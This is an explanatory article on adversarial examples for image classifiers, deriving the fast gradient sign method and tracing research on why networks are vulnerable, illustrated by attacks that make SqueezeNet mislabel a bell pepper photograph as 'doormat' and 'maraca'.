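# Adversarial examples on image classifiers: FGSM on a bell pepper image, and how attacks are classified

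## Classifiers, input gradients and small changes to images

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The best-known examples are photographs. A person usually sees the same object in the original and the altered copy, but the model labels them differently. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) gives an example in which the image-recognition network SqueezeNet labels a standard test photograph of peppers "bell pepper" before the change and "doormat" after it. An attacker computes such a change using a few facts about how a network turns an image into a label.

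### From pixels to a label

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. In the common 8-bit format, these are whole numbers from 0 to 255. SqueezeNet takes images of 227 × 227 pixels, so its input for the pepper photograph is a list of 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 numbers. Software often divides every value by 255 first, so that the values run from 0 to 1 and neighbouring values differ by 1/255, or about 0.004.

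A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns one label from a fixed set. In a neural network, the function is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants and passes the results through a simple non-linear function. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, separate the last step of this chain from the rest, and the separation matters for attacks. Everything up to the last step yields one raw score per class, positive or negative and of any size. These scores are the logits. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, zₖ into probabilities:

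pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the label is the class with the highest probability. For example, a toy classifier with the classes bell pepper, cucumber and doormat might compute the logits 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 23.80, gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the label is "bell pepper". The highest probability can be much lower than this. SqueezeNet labels the unaltered photograph "bell pepper" with a probability of only 0.41.

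Cross-entropy loss measures how badly a prediction fits the correct label. For a single image, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In the toy case, where that probability is 0.844, the loss is about 0.17. It rises to 0.89 for a probability of 0.41 and to 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Training lowers the loss, so an attacker who wants a wrong answer does the reverse and raises it.

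### Two gradients from one calculation

Training lowers the loss by using the gradient with respect to the weights. This is a list of derivatives, which measure how the loss would change if each weight moved a little while the image stayed the same. The input gradient is the same kind of list for the pixel values, with the weights held fixed. For the pepper photograph it has 154,587 entries, one per value. The sign of each entry shows whether the loss would rise if that value were raised slightly (positive) or lowered slightly (negative).

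The smallest possible network makes the symmetry plain. Let a single unit compute the weighted sum z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ and convert z into a probability p that the image belongs to the first of two classes. Let y be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The two derivatives of the cross-entropy loss L are then

∂L/∂wᵢ = (p − y) · xᵢ  and  ∂L/∂xᵢ = (p − y) · wᵢ

Both contain the same error, p − y. In training the pixel value multiplies it; in an attack the weight does.

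Deeper networks need a longer version of the same calculation. Backpropagation applies the chain rule backwards from the loss through each layer, computing the derivative for every weight. If it continues past the first layer's weights to the input, it also computes the derivative for every pixel value. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that this takes little computation. Anyone who can train a network can also use backpropagation to attack it, provided that they have access to its weights.

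### Perturbations, budgets and norms

An attacker alters an image x by adding a perturbation δ, which has one number for each colour channel of each pixel. The values of the altered image, x + δ, must stay within the permitted range for it to be a valid image. Most work on attacks measures the size of δ in one of three ways. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one value, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, and the L0 norm is the number of values that changed.

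Take four successive values of an image and change them by 3, 0, −4 and 0 steps.

| Norm | Calculation | On the 0–255 scale | On the 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | largest of 3, 0, 4, 0 | 4 | 0.016 |
| L2 | √(3² + 0² + 4² + 0²) | 5 | 0.020 |
| L0 | values that changed | 2 | 2 |

Two of the three answers depend on the scale, so a bare "4" tells a reader nothing until the scale is known. The attack library *Foolbox* (2017) deals with this by dividing pixel values by the width of the permitted range before it measures anything. L0 has a trap of its own. If the first three values in the example are the red, green and blue of one pixel, then two values have changed but only one pixel has. *Foolbox* counts values; Carlini and Wagner count pixels. (Strictly speaking L0 is not a norm at all, as *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (2020) notes. Doubling every change should double a norm,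 and it leaves this count where it was.)

The budget, ε, is the largest perturbation an attack may use, measured in a stated norm and on a stated scale. Corbino's budget for the peppers is 16/255 in L∞, which lets any number of the image's values move up or down by as much as 16 steps out of 255. A perturbation can be small in one norm and large in another. On a scale of 0 to 1, moving all 154,587 values by the full 16 steps gives an L∞ norm of 0.063 but an L2 norm of about 24.7. Changing a single value from 0 to 255 gives an L2 norm of only 1, but the L∞ norm is also 1, about 16 times Corbino's budget.

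Each image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each label. The label changes at the decision boundary, where the two leading classes have equal logits. A budget defines a neighbourhood around the original image, which is a box for L∞ and a ball for L2. An adversarial example exists within the budget if part of that neighbourhood lies across the boundary. An attack can miss an adversarial example that exists, so a failed attack doesn't prove that there are none.

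### The discoveries of 2013

Research on deliberately evading classifiers began before the work on neural networks that made it famous. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field by two of its participants, traces it to 2004, when researchers showed that changing a few well-chosen words could get a spam email past a linear filter. A linear filter gives each word a weight, so the spammer starts with the words that have the largest weights. Many researchers hoped that non-linear classifiers would be harder to fool. As late as 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a non-linear detector, and they attributed this result to the detector's non-linearity.

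That hope ended within the year. In a 2013 paper, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which they posted online in 2017, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), including Šrndić and Laskov, used the gradient to choose the changes. Their classifiers gave malicious inputs positive scores and legitimate ones negative scores, with the decision boundary at zero. The attack started from a malicious input and took small steps in the direction that lowered the score fastest. If a step moved the input further from the original than a set distance, equivalent to a budget, the attack pulled it back.

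To make the effect visible, Biggio and colleagues first attacked a classifier of handwritten digits, on images of 28 × 28 grey pixels, and changed a "3" until the classifier labelled it "7". The attack could change the image by at most 5,000 grey levels in total, an average of about six per pixel. The result looked only faintly like a 7. On malicious PDF files, where the attacker could add keywords but not remove them, five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear classifier. Neural networks seemed much more robust, but mainly because their score was nearly flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the descent could not get started. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew each file towards known legitimate ones, the descent could make progress.

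Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, came to the same phenomenon from another side and gave it its name. They were trying to understand what deep networks had learned. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the nearest image that the network would label l:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l and every value of x + δ in [0, 1]

Here f is the function that maps an image to a label. The exact problem is hard to solve because the label changes in jumps, so f has no useful gradient. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" therefore minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for label l, using L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine. It searched for a weighting that gave a small perturbation and the wrong label.

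According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues expected substantial changes to the background or to the shape of the object, but the changes were almost invisible. They altered a varied set of photographs so that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled them all "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 per value on the 0–1 scale, less than two steps out of 255. The researchers report finding close adversarial examples for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. This contradicted a common assumption that images very near a correctly classified one will share its label.

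Random noise reduces accuracy much less than adversarial perturbations do. A classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right with so much noise added that people could hardly read them. Adversarial perturbations with about one-sixteenth of the spread reduced accuracy to zero. Some adversarial examples also fooled networks trained on entirely different images. One such network had an error rate of 5.9% on adversarial examples, compared with 2.4% on images with random noise of about the same size. Enlarging the perturbations by about 60% raised the error rate to 43%.

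Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets of the input space, scattered so densely that one lies near almost every image. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues gave a simpler explanation based on a weighted sum. Suppose a score is the sum of n values, each multiplied by a weight of average size m. If every value changes by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by ε · m · n, while the L∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε however large n is. For an image of 154,587 values, scaled to run from 0 to 1, changing each by one step of 1/255 raises the score by about 606m. This is as much as moving 606 values of average weight across their full range. Random steps of the same size mostly cancel, and with weights of equal size they typically shift the score by only about 1.5m.

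This is exact only for linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that deep networks behave linearly enough for it to apply to them too. Their main evidence was the success of the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the input gradient.

### What "imperceptible" assumes

The perturbations of 2013 were very hard to see, and "imperceptible" became a common description of adversarial perturbations in general. But a norm measures only the numerical difference between two images. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) states that closeness in such a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a photograph that is slightly shifted or rotated. A viewer will barely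 notice the change, yet the norm of the difference can be large because nearly every pixel now holds its neighbour's value.

A small enough budget keeps the changes invisible. Carlini and Wagner fooled a large image network by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which nobody can see. At larger budgets, visibility also depends on the pattern of the changes. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) describes a test in which ten people saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with an L∞ budget of 16 steps, and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from each of two others, a large difference for attacks with the same budget. Because all 40 images were altered and half had to be chosen, these figures rank the attacks by how altered their images looked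 and are not detection rates.

Researchers also disagree about which budgets count as imperceptible. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six election-security experts examined physical adversarial examples and chose 16/255 by majority vote as an imperceptible level for L∞, with a separate level for each other norm. *RAID* (2025), a collection of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, avoids calling even 8/255 imperceptible. Its measurements give some reason for caution. The altered pictures averaged 0.85 at 8/255 and 0.63 at 16/255 on SSIM, a structural similarity score that is 1 for identical images. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) used a learned measure of image distance and found that distortion at 8/255 was close to that of cropping two pixels and resizing,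 but acknowledged that some of the changes are visible on close inspection.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that imperceptibility is an assumption about what the attacker must achieve, and that norms are used as a stand-in for it. They add that the perturbations in later work are usually large enough to see. Corbino's definition requires the clean and altered images to "look identical to a human", and his budget is 16/255. He tested how the network responded to the pepper images but did not test how people did.

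## The fast gradient sign method: one step along the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes an adversarial perturbation from a single input gradient. It is the attack that changes SqueezeNet's label for the pepper photograph to "doormat". Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it in 2014 with a one-line formula:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here y is the correct label of the image x, L is the loss and ∇ₓL is the input gradient. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0. The L-BFGS search of 2013 had to solve an optimisation problem for every image, whereas FGSM needs only one backward pass through the network.

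### Deriving the step

The attacker wants the perturbation that raises the loss most without exceeding the budget. Finding it exactly is hard, because the loss of a deep network is a complicated function of all the pixel values at once. FGSM replaces the loss near the image with a linear approximation:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ

The numbers g₁, …, gₙ are the entries of the input gradient. The first term on the right doesn't depend on δ, so the attacker only has to make the sum as large as possible.

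An L∞ budget lets each δᵢ range from −ε to ε regardless of the other values, so the attacker can maximize each product gᵢδᵢ separately. The product is largest at δᵢ = ε if gᵢ is positive and at δᵢ = −ε if gᵢ is negative. If gᵢ is zero, any δᵢ gives the same product, and the sign function sets δᵢ to zero. The full step is therefore ε · sign(g), and the predicted rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). A pixel value that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it a lot, because moving it the full ε doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

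Under an L2 budget it isn't free. The squares of all the changes may add up to at most ε², so a change to one value leaves less for the others. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the sum g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ can't exceed the Euclidean length of g times that of δ, and that it reaches this limit when δ points in the same direction as g. The best step is then

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

and the predicted rise is ε‖g‖₂. This version keeps the relative sizes of the gradient entries. Take an image of four values with the gradient 0.6, −0.3, 0.2 and 0, and a budget of 0.1.

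| Budget measured in | Best step | Predicted rise | Rise if the attacker uses the other direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.110 | 0.082 |
| L2 | 0.086, −0.043, 0.029, 0 | 0.070 | 0.064 |

For a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label t and lowers the loss for that label:

δ = −ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

A targeted attack changes both the label and the sign of the step, because changing only the label would push the image away from the class the attacker wants.

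Goodfellow and colleagues tried a relative of this on pure random noise, using a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They added a multiple of the gradient of the chosen class's probability. One step produced the chosen label 75.3% of the time on average. It always worked for frogs and trucks but worked only 24.7% of the time for airplanes. They warned that the rate might fall with more classes, since a step towards one class can raise another by accident. (These noise images are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, because there was never an object in them to misclassify.)

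### The algorithm in order

1. Run the image forward through the network and keep the logits, along with the intermediate results that backpropagation needs.
2. Choose the label for the loss. In an untargeted attack this is the correct label or, if the attacker doesn't know it, the label that the network has just predicted. In a targeted attack it is the label that the attacker wants.
3. Compute the cross-entropy loss for that label.
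4. Backpropagate from the loss to the pixel values to get the input gradient.
5. Take the sign of every entry.
6. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to the image, or subtract them if the attack is targeted.
7. Clip the result, so that any value below 0 becomes 0 and any value above 1 becomes 1.

A second forward pass then tells the attacker whether the label has changed.

Step 2 can fail without warning if the network has already mislabelled the image. Attacking the predicted label then pushes the image away from the wrong label, possibly towards the correct one.

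Clipping matters most in very bright and very dark areas. With ε at 16 steps out of 255, a value of 250 would rise to 266, and clipping returns it to 255, so it moves by 5 steps instead of 16. The change stays within ε because clipping only moves a value back towards where it started. The 2014 formula has no clipping step.

Many networks shift and rescale pixel values before the first layer, so the attacker has to apply ε on the scale in which the budget is stated. If the budget is a whole number of 8-bit steps, the altered image can be saved as an ordinary image file without rounding.

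### The sign step compared with random noise

Concrete weights show what the weighted-sum argument from the previous section means for a label. Let the score be the lead of one class over another, that is, the difference between their logits, and let each of its 154,587 weights be either 0.001 or −0.001. With ε = 16/255, or about 0.063, FGSM shifts the score by

154,587 × 0.001 × 0.0627 ≈ 9.7

With random signs, the average shift is zero, and because the individual shifts are independent, their variances add up. The standard deviation of the total is

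√154,587 × 0.001 × 0.0627 ≈ 0.025

The sign perturbation is about 393 times as effective as a typical random one of the same size. This ratio is n/√n = √n, where n is the number of input values, and it doesn't depend on ε or the size of the weights.

Softmax amplifies the difference because the odds between two classes depend exponentially on the gap between their logits. A shift of 9.7 in that gap changes the odds by a factor of about 16,000, while a shift of 0.025 changes them by 2.5%. In the toy classifier of the previous section, "bell pepper" led "cucumber" by 2. With the weights used here, FGSM could erase that lead with changes of 3.3 steps out of 255. With random signs, even at the full 16 steps, the result would have to be 81 standard deviations from the average to erase it.

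The figure of 9.7 depends on the assumed weights, and a network with more inputs may have smaller weights. The advantage over random noise remains either way.

### The results of 2014

The best-known demonstration uses a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow and colleagues applied FGSM with ε = 0.007 to GoogLeNet, a network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, and the network labelled the altered image "gibbon". According to the paper, 0.007 on GoogLeNet's input scale matches the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, so each value moved by one step out of 255. On a scale of 0 to 1, a change of 0.007 would be almost two steps.

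They also measured error rates on whole test sets. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Classifier | Test set | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

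The shallow softmax classifier has a single layer of weighted sums. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Each unit of an RBF (radial basis function) network responds only to inputs near a particular point, so the network has low confidence in every class for inputs far from the training images.

The budgets in this table are much larger than the panda's. A change of 0.25 on MNIST is about 64 steps out of 255, which is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because each pixel in these images means either "ink" or "no ink", and people can still read the digits. The CIFAR-10 budget is on a different scale because preprocessing had given the pixel values a standard deviation of about 0.5, so ε = 0.1 there does not correspond to 25 steps.

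Because FGSM takes little computation, it also made a defence practical. In adversarial training, the network learns from altered images as well as clean ones, and new altered images must be generated throughout training. On MNIST, this reduced a maxout network's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained another maxout network on images in which every pixel was randomly moved up or down by ε. Its error rate under FGSM was still 86.2%. Random noise of the same size almost never moves an image in a harmful direction, so the network learns little from it.

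### Are networks too linear?

For the simplest classifiers, such as logistic regression, FGSM finds exactly the most damaging perturbation that an L∞ budget allows, because the model passes one weighted sum through a function that always increases. On the task of telling threes from sevens, FGSM raised a logistic regression model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. Besides the success of FGSM itself, they offered three pieces of evidence. First, when they moved an image of a "4" along the FGSM direction, the plotted logits followed straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. Second, the RBF network, which is far from linear, was fooled less often and with very little confidence. Third, they tested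 other classifiers on images made to fool a maxout network. When a softmax classifier and the maxout network both mislabelled an image, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the RBF network and the maxout network.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the assumption directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019). Many networks consist of weighted sums and ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero if it is not. Such a network is exactly linear until a unit switches on or off. Along a straight line between two images, these switches divide the network's behaviour into linear segments, and Sotoudeh and Thakur devised an algorithm that finds all of them. If an image and its FGSM copy were in the same linear region, the line between them would have a single segment.

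The FGSM line had many segments. In one set of results for normally trained networks, it had a median of 1.36 times as many segments per unit of length as a line in a random direction. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so the difference did not hold for every image.

Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that a line with many small kinks can still be almost straight, so they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line to the adversarial example. The average error was above 250%. They concluded that the tangent at the image poorly approximates the network's behaviour along that line, and that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption.

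Theoretical work on random networks points the other way. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study networks with one hidden layer and randomly drawn weights. The output is a single number, and its sign is the label. For an input of d values, scaled to have length √d, they prove that three things hold with high probability:

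- The output is of ordinary size, around 1.
- The gradient also has a length of around 1.
- The gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d.

A step of length c along the gradient, in the direction that pushes the output toward the opposite sign, therefore shifts the output by about c. A step of some fixed length is then enough to flip the label. As the number of input values d grows, the ratio of this step's length to the input's length shrinks as 1/√d, which is about 0.25% for 154,587 values.

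The proof limits how many hidden units the network may have. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, remove the limit and extend the result to deeper networks. They also need less linearity, because the function only has to be approximately linear along the gradient, the line the attack follows. Both proofs use the L2 version of the step rather than the sign version.

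The theorem that Bubeck and colleagues regard as a theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis applies only to networks with random weights, before any training. Sotoudeh and Thakur measured trained networks, and their results suggest that training makes the function much less linear. But their 250% figure compares whole gradients. An attack can work as long as the loss keeps rising along the line it follows, even if the gradient turns sharply in other directions. If FGSM can change a label where the linear approximation is this poor, its success is only weak evidence that networks are linear.

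Robust networks pose a more serious problem for the phrase "too linear". Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear segments for the same change in input, so they were both more linear and more robust. This is consistent with the derivation of FGSM, because the predicted damage depends on how steep the loss is, and a straight line can be nearly flat. Linearity explains how thousands of tiny changes can add up, but not why ordinary training produces such steep slopes in directions that mean nothing to people.

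### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the slopes exist because they help the network classify images. Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so a network will use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as a function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, so that its sign tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker applies the worst perturbation within the budget to each image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. It improves accuracy on clean images, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the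 label.

In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a target class at random and altered the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the image with the target class, so a picture of a dog might carry the label "ship" while still looking like a dog. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. They argue that the network can only have learned this from the perturbations, because nothing else in the pictures matched the labels.

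In a harder version, each class had one fixed target class, so the visible content of the training pictures consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data.

A second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features from the data. They built new training images that kept mainly what an adversarially trained network responds to. A network trained normally on these images had 85.4% accuracy on clean test images and 21.85% under attack with an L2 budget of 0.5. Under the same attack, normal training on the original images gave 0% and adversarial training gave 70.9%, so the new images provided only part of the robustness of adversarial training.

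Montanari and Wu describe this account as compatible with the linear one, and a fragile feature could well be a long weighted sum of pixel values of the kind that FGSM exploits. Ilyas and colleagues reject local linearity as a full explanation, partly because less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. Their own account does not cover the random networks in the theorems, because a network with random weights has learned no features from data, yet a single step still flips its label. Ilyas and colleagues allow for other causes, and they cite adversarial examples, constructed by Preetum Nakkiran, from which a new network learns nothing useful.

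### Later replies: fragments, bugs and interference

Researchers have since debated what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small pieces of features people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features should be called useful at all, reasoning that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

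Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* that there are two kinds of adversarial example. Some change features that other networks also use, while others, which they call adversarial bugs, exploit a weakness specific to one network. To tell them apart, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and measured how far each perturbation shifted the copies' average output. A score of 1 means the average output shifted as much as it would between two clean images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the output hardly changed, which marks the example as a bug.

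The table gives the share of successful CIFAR-10 attacks that scored below 0.1, for L∞ budgets. The second column of results is for sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method for finding weights at which the loss stays low even if they shift a little.

| Budget | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

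On these figures, the account of Ilyas and colleagues fits nearly all attacks at 8/255 and a minority of those at 1/255. Two further tests support the division. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with examples designed not to fool the copies, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 62.0% to 11.3%, close to guessing. Random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes also returned 85.7% of these examples to their original label, while 95.1% of the ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label.

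The loss forms a sharp dip around the bugs, but around feature-based examples it curves about as much as it does around natural images, so a linear explanation fits the feature-based examples better. The percentages come from an attack that takes 100 gradient steps, and a single FGSM step might produce a different mixture of the two kinds. Crawford and colleagues also expect no sharp boundary between them.

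Two papers from 2025 examine superposition inside the network as a possible cause of adversarial examples. In superposition, a layer with a few hundred dimensions can represent thousands of features by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles. The features then interfere with each other, so activating one slightly activates others. Natural images activate few features at once, which keeps the interference small. An attacker can slightly activate many features, chosen so that their interference pushes one target feature in the same direction. These small effects add up as they did in the linear example, with features in place of pixels.

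In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this on small linear networks that had to represent several classes in a narrow layer. They derived the best L2 step from each network's weights, using the Cauchy–Schwarz argument above. Attacks found by following the gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this predicted step (1 means the same direction), compared with 0 for random perturbations. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable but not necessary.

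Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, more superposition generally made the network easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They also tested ResNet18, an image network trained on ImageNet. Nobody can count its features directly, so they trained a second network to rebuild its internal activations from a small number of features at a time. This worked better for the adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, which is the expected result if those versions have less superposition. Gorton and Lewis had no method for the reverse experiment, reducing superposition in ResNet18 to see whether it becomes more robust.

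## The bell pepper image: FGSM and PGD on SqueezeNet

The pepper photograph is peppers.png, a file that comes with MATLAB, a programming environment for numerical work. In the first version of his preprint, from May 2026, Corbino shrank the photograph to 128 × 128 grey pixels and randomly raised or lowered each pixel's brightness by 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. This imitated the look of an attack, but he did not attack a network. In the July revision, he used the colour photograph at 227 × 227 pixels and attacked SqueezeNet.

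One FGSM step at ε = 16/255 changed the label from "bell pepper", with a probability of 0.41, to "doormat". Corbino then ran projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small sign steps. It recomputes the gradient before each step and clips any change that exceeds the perturbation budget. After twenty steps of 2/255, the label was "maraca", with a probability close to 1.

### The size of the change

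The L2 length of 24.7 from the first section is the square root of the number of values multiplied by the change to each:

√154,587 × 16/255 ≈ 393.2 × 0.0627 ≈ 24.7

This is the maximum L2 length, because clipping can shorten the perturbation where a value lies within 16 levels of 0 or 255. The reduction can be slight. For a change of two levels in a 224 × 224 image, the formula gives 3.04, and *Feature Squeezing* (2017) reports an L2 length of 3.009 for FGSM at about that budget. The same maximum applies to PGD, because its twenty steps could change a value by 40 levels, but the budget limits the change to 16.

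The 2014 panda attack worked with a much smaller perturbation. It changed each value by one level, for an L2 length of about 1.5, so the pepper perturbation can be 16 times as long. Corbino chose 16/255 because it is the standard budget for such attacks, not because it is the smallest that works.

MathWorks' *Generate Untargeted and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Image Classification*, a worked example from the company that makes MATLAB, also attacks SqueezeNet, using a photograph of a golden retriever. FGSM needed a budget of only a single level to change the label to "Saluki", another breed of dog. The basic iterative method (BIM), a close relative of PGD, produced two more wrong labels for the same photograph, one of them in MathWorks' *findAdversarialExamples*, the reference page for the attack function.

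| Photograph | Attack | Budget (levels) | Steps | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peppers | FGSM | 16 | 1 of 16 levels | doormat |
| Peppers | PGD | 16 | 20 of 2 levels | maraca |
| Golden retriever | FGSM | 1 | 1 of 2 levels, cut to the budget | Saluki |
| Golden retriever | BIM | 10 | 2 of 1 level | Italian greyhound |
| Golden retriever | BIM, targeted | 5 | 30 of 1 level | great white shark |

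### Moving away from the clean prediction

Both of Corbino's attacks raise the cross-entropy loss for "bell pepper", the label SqueezeNet predicts for the clean image. The image file has no ImageNet label, but the prediction was correct, so using the true label would have given the same gradient. The programmer can also supply the true label by hand, as in TensorFlow's tutorial *Adversarial example using FGSM*, which attacks a photograph of a Labrador.

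PGD has to keep the same label in the loss for all twenty steps. If it switched to the network's latest prediction at each step, it would start pushing the image away from "maraca" as soon as the network predicted that label, possibly back towards "bell pepper".

Nothing in this loss singles out doormats or maracas. Its derivative with respect to each logit is

∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ for every other class k, and pᵧ − 1 for the class y in the loss

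The toy classifier from the first section gave bell pepper, cucumber and doormat probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the derivatives of the loss with respect to their logits are −0.156, 0.114 and 0.042. Raising the loss means lowering the pepper logit and raising the others in proportion to their probabilities. For the real photograph, the derivative for the pepper logit is −0.59, and the derivatives for the other 999 classes add up to 0.59.

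FGSM uses this mixture once, while PGD recomputes it at each step. A wrong class that gains probability therefore gets more weight in the next step, which raises its probability again. Once "maraca" has nearly all the probability, further steps mostly widen the gap between the maraca and pepper logits. This feedback can bring an untargeted attack to a probability close to 1 for a class that the attacker did not choose.

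### Why a doormat?

"Doormat" and "maraca" look arbitrary as labels for a bell pepper in a way that "Saluki" doesn't for a golden retriever. This is partly because ImageNet's 1,000 classes include 130 kinds of dog and other canines but only 13 vegetables.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021), Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues studied which wrong labels adversarial examples receive. They made each example on one of seven networks, including SqueezeNet, and kept those that also fooled another network. About 71% of the examples got a label that was already among the network's five most probable classes for the clean image. Examples made from canines kept a canine label 84.6% of the time, but those made from vegetables kept a vegetable label only 28.2% of the time.

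Chance accounts for much of that gap. A wrong label picked at random would be another canine 12.9% of the time and another vegetable 1.2% of the time. Vegetable images were mislabelled as another vegetable about 23 times as often as chance would predict, compared with 6.5 times for dogs mislabelled as another canine. There are few classes similar to a pepper, so a pepper image's wrong label will usually be some other sort of object.

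"Doormat" may well have been among SqueezeNet's top five for the clean photograph, but this is a guess because Corbino doesn't list the runners-up. The counts of Ozbulak and colleagues come from examples that transferred between networks, with a budget of 38/255, and the proportions could differ when the attacker uses the target's own gradient.

### What a confidence of 0.41 says about distance

How close the photograph lay to the decision boundary depends on the gap between the two leading logits, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities. A top probability of 0.41 doesn't determine this gap, so it doesn't show that the photograph was close to the boundary and easy to push over it. If the runner-up had a probability of 0.40, the gap would be 0.02. If the other 999 classes shared the remaining 0.59 equally, it would be about 6.5.

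Even when the gap is known, it doesn't determine how much the pixel values must change to close it, because that also depends on how fast the gap shrinks as the image changes. With the weights assumed in the previous section, closing a gap of 2 took changes of 3.3 levels. If the weights were four times as large, changes of 0.8 levels would be enough.

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, tested how well the gap predicts the distance. Computing the exact distance is intractable for deep networks, so they estimated it with an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. In all but two of the adversarially trained networks they tested on small photographs, the two measures ranked images similarly, with a correlation of up to 0.86. They warn that the distances may mean little for ordinary networks, where practically every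 image is close to the boundary.

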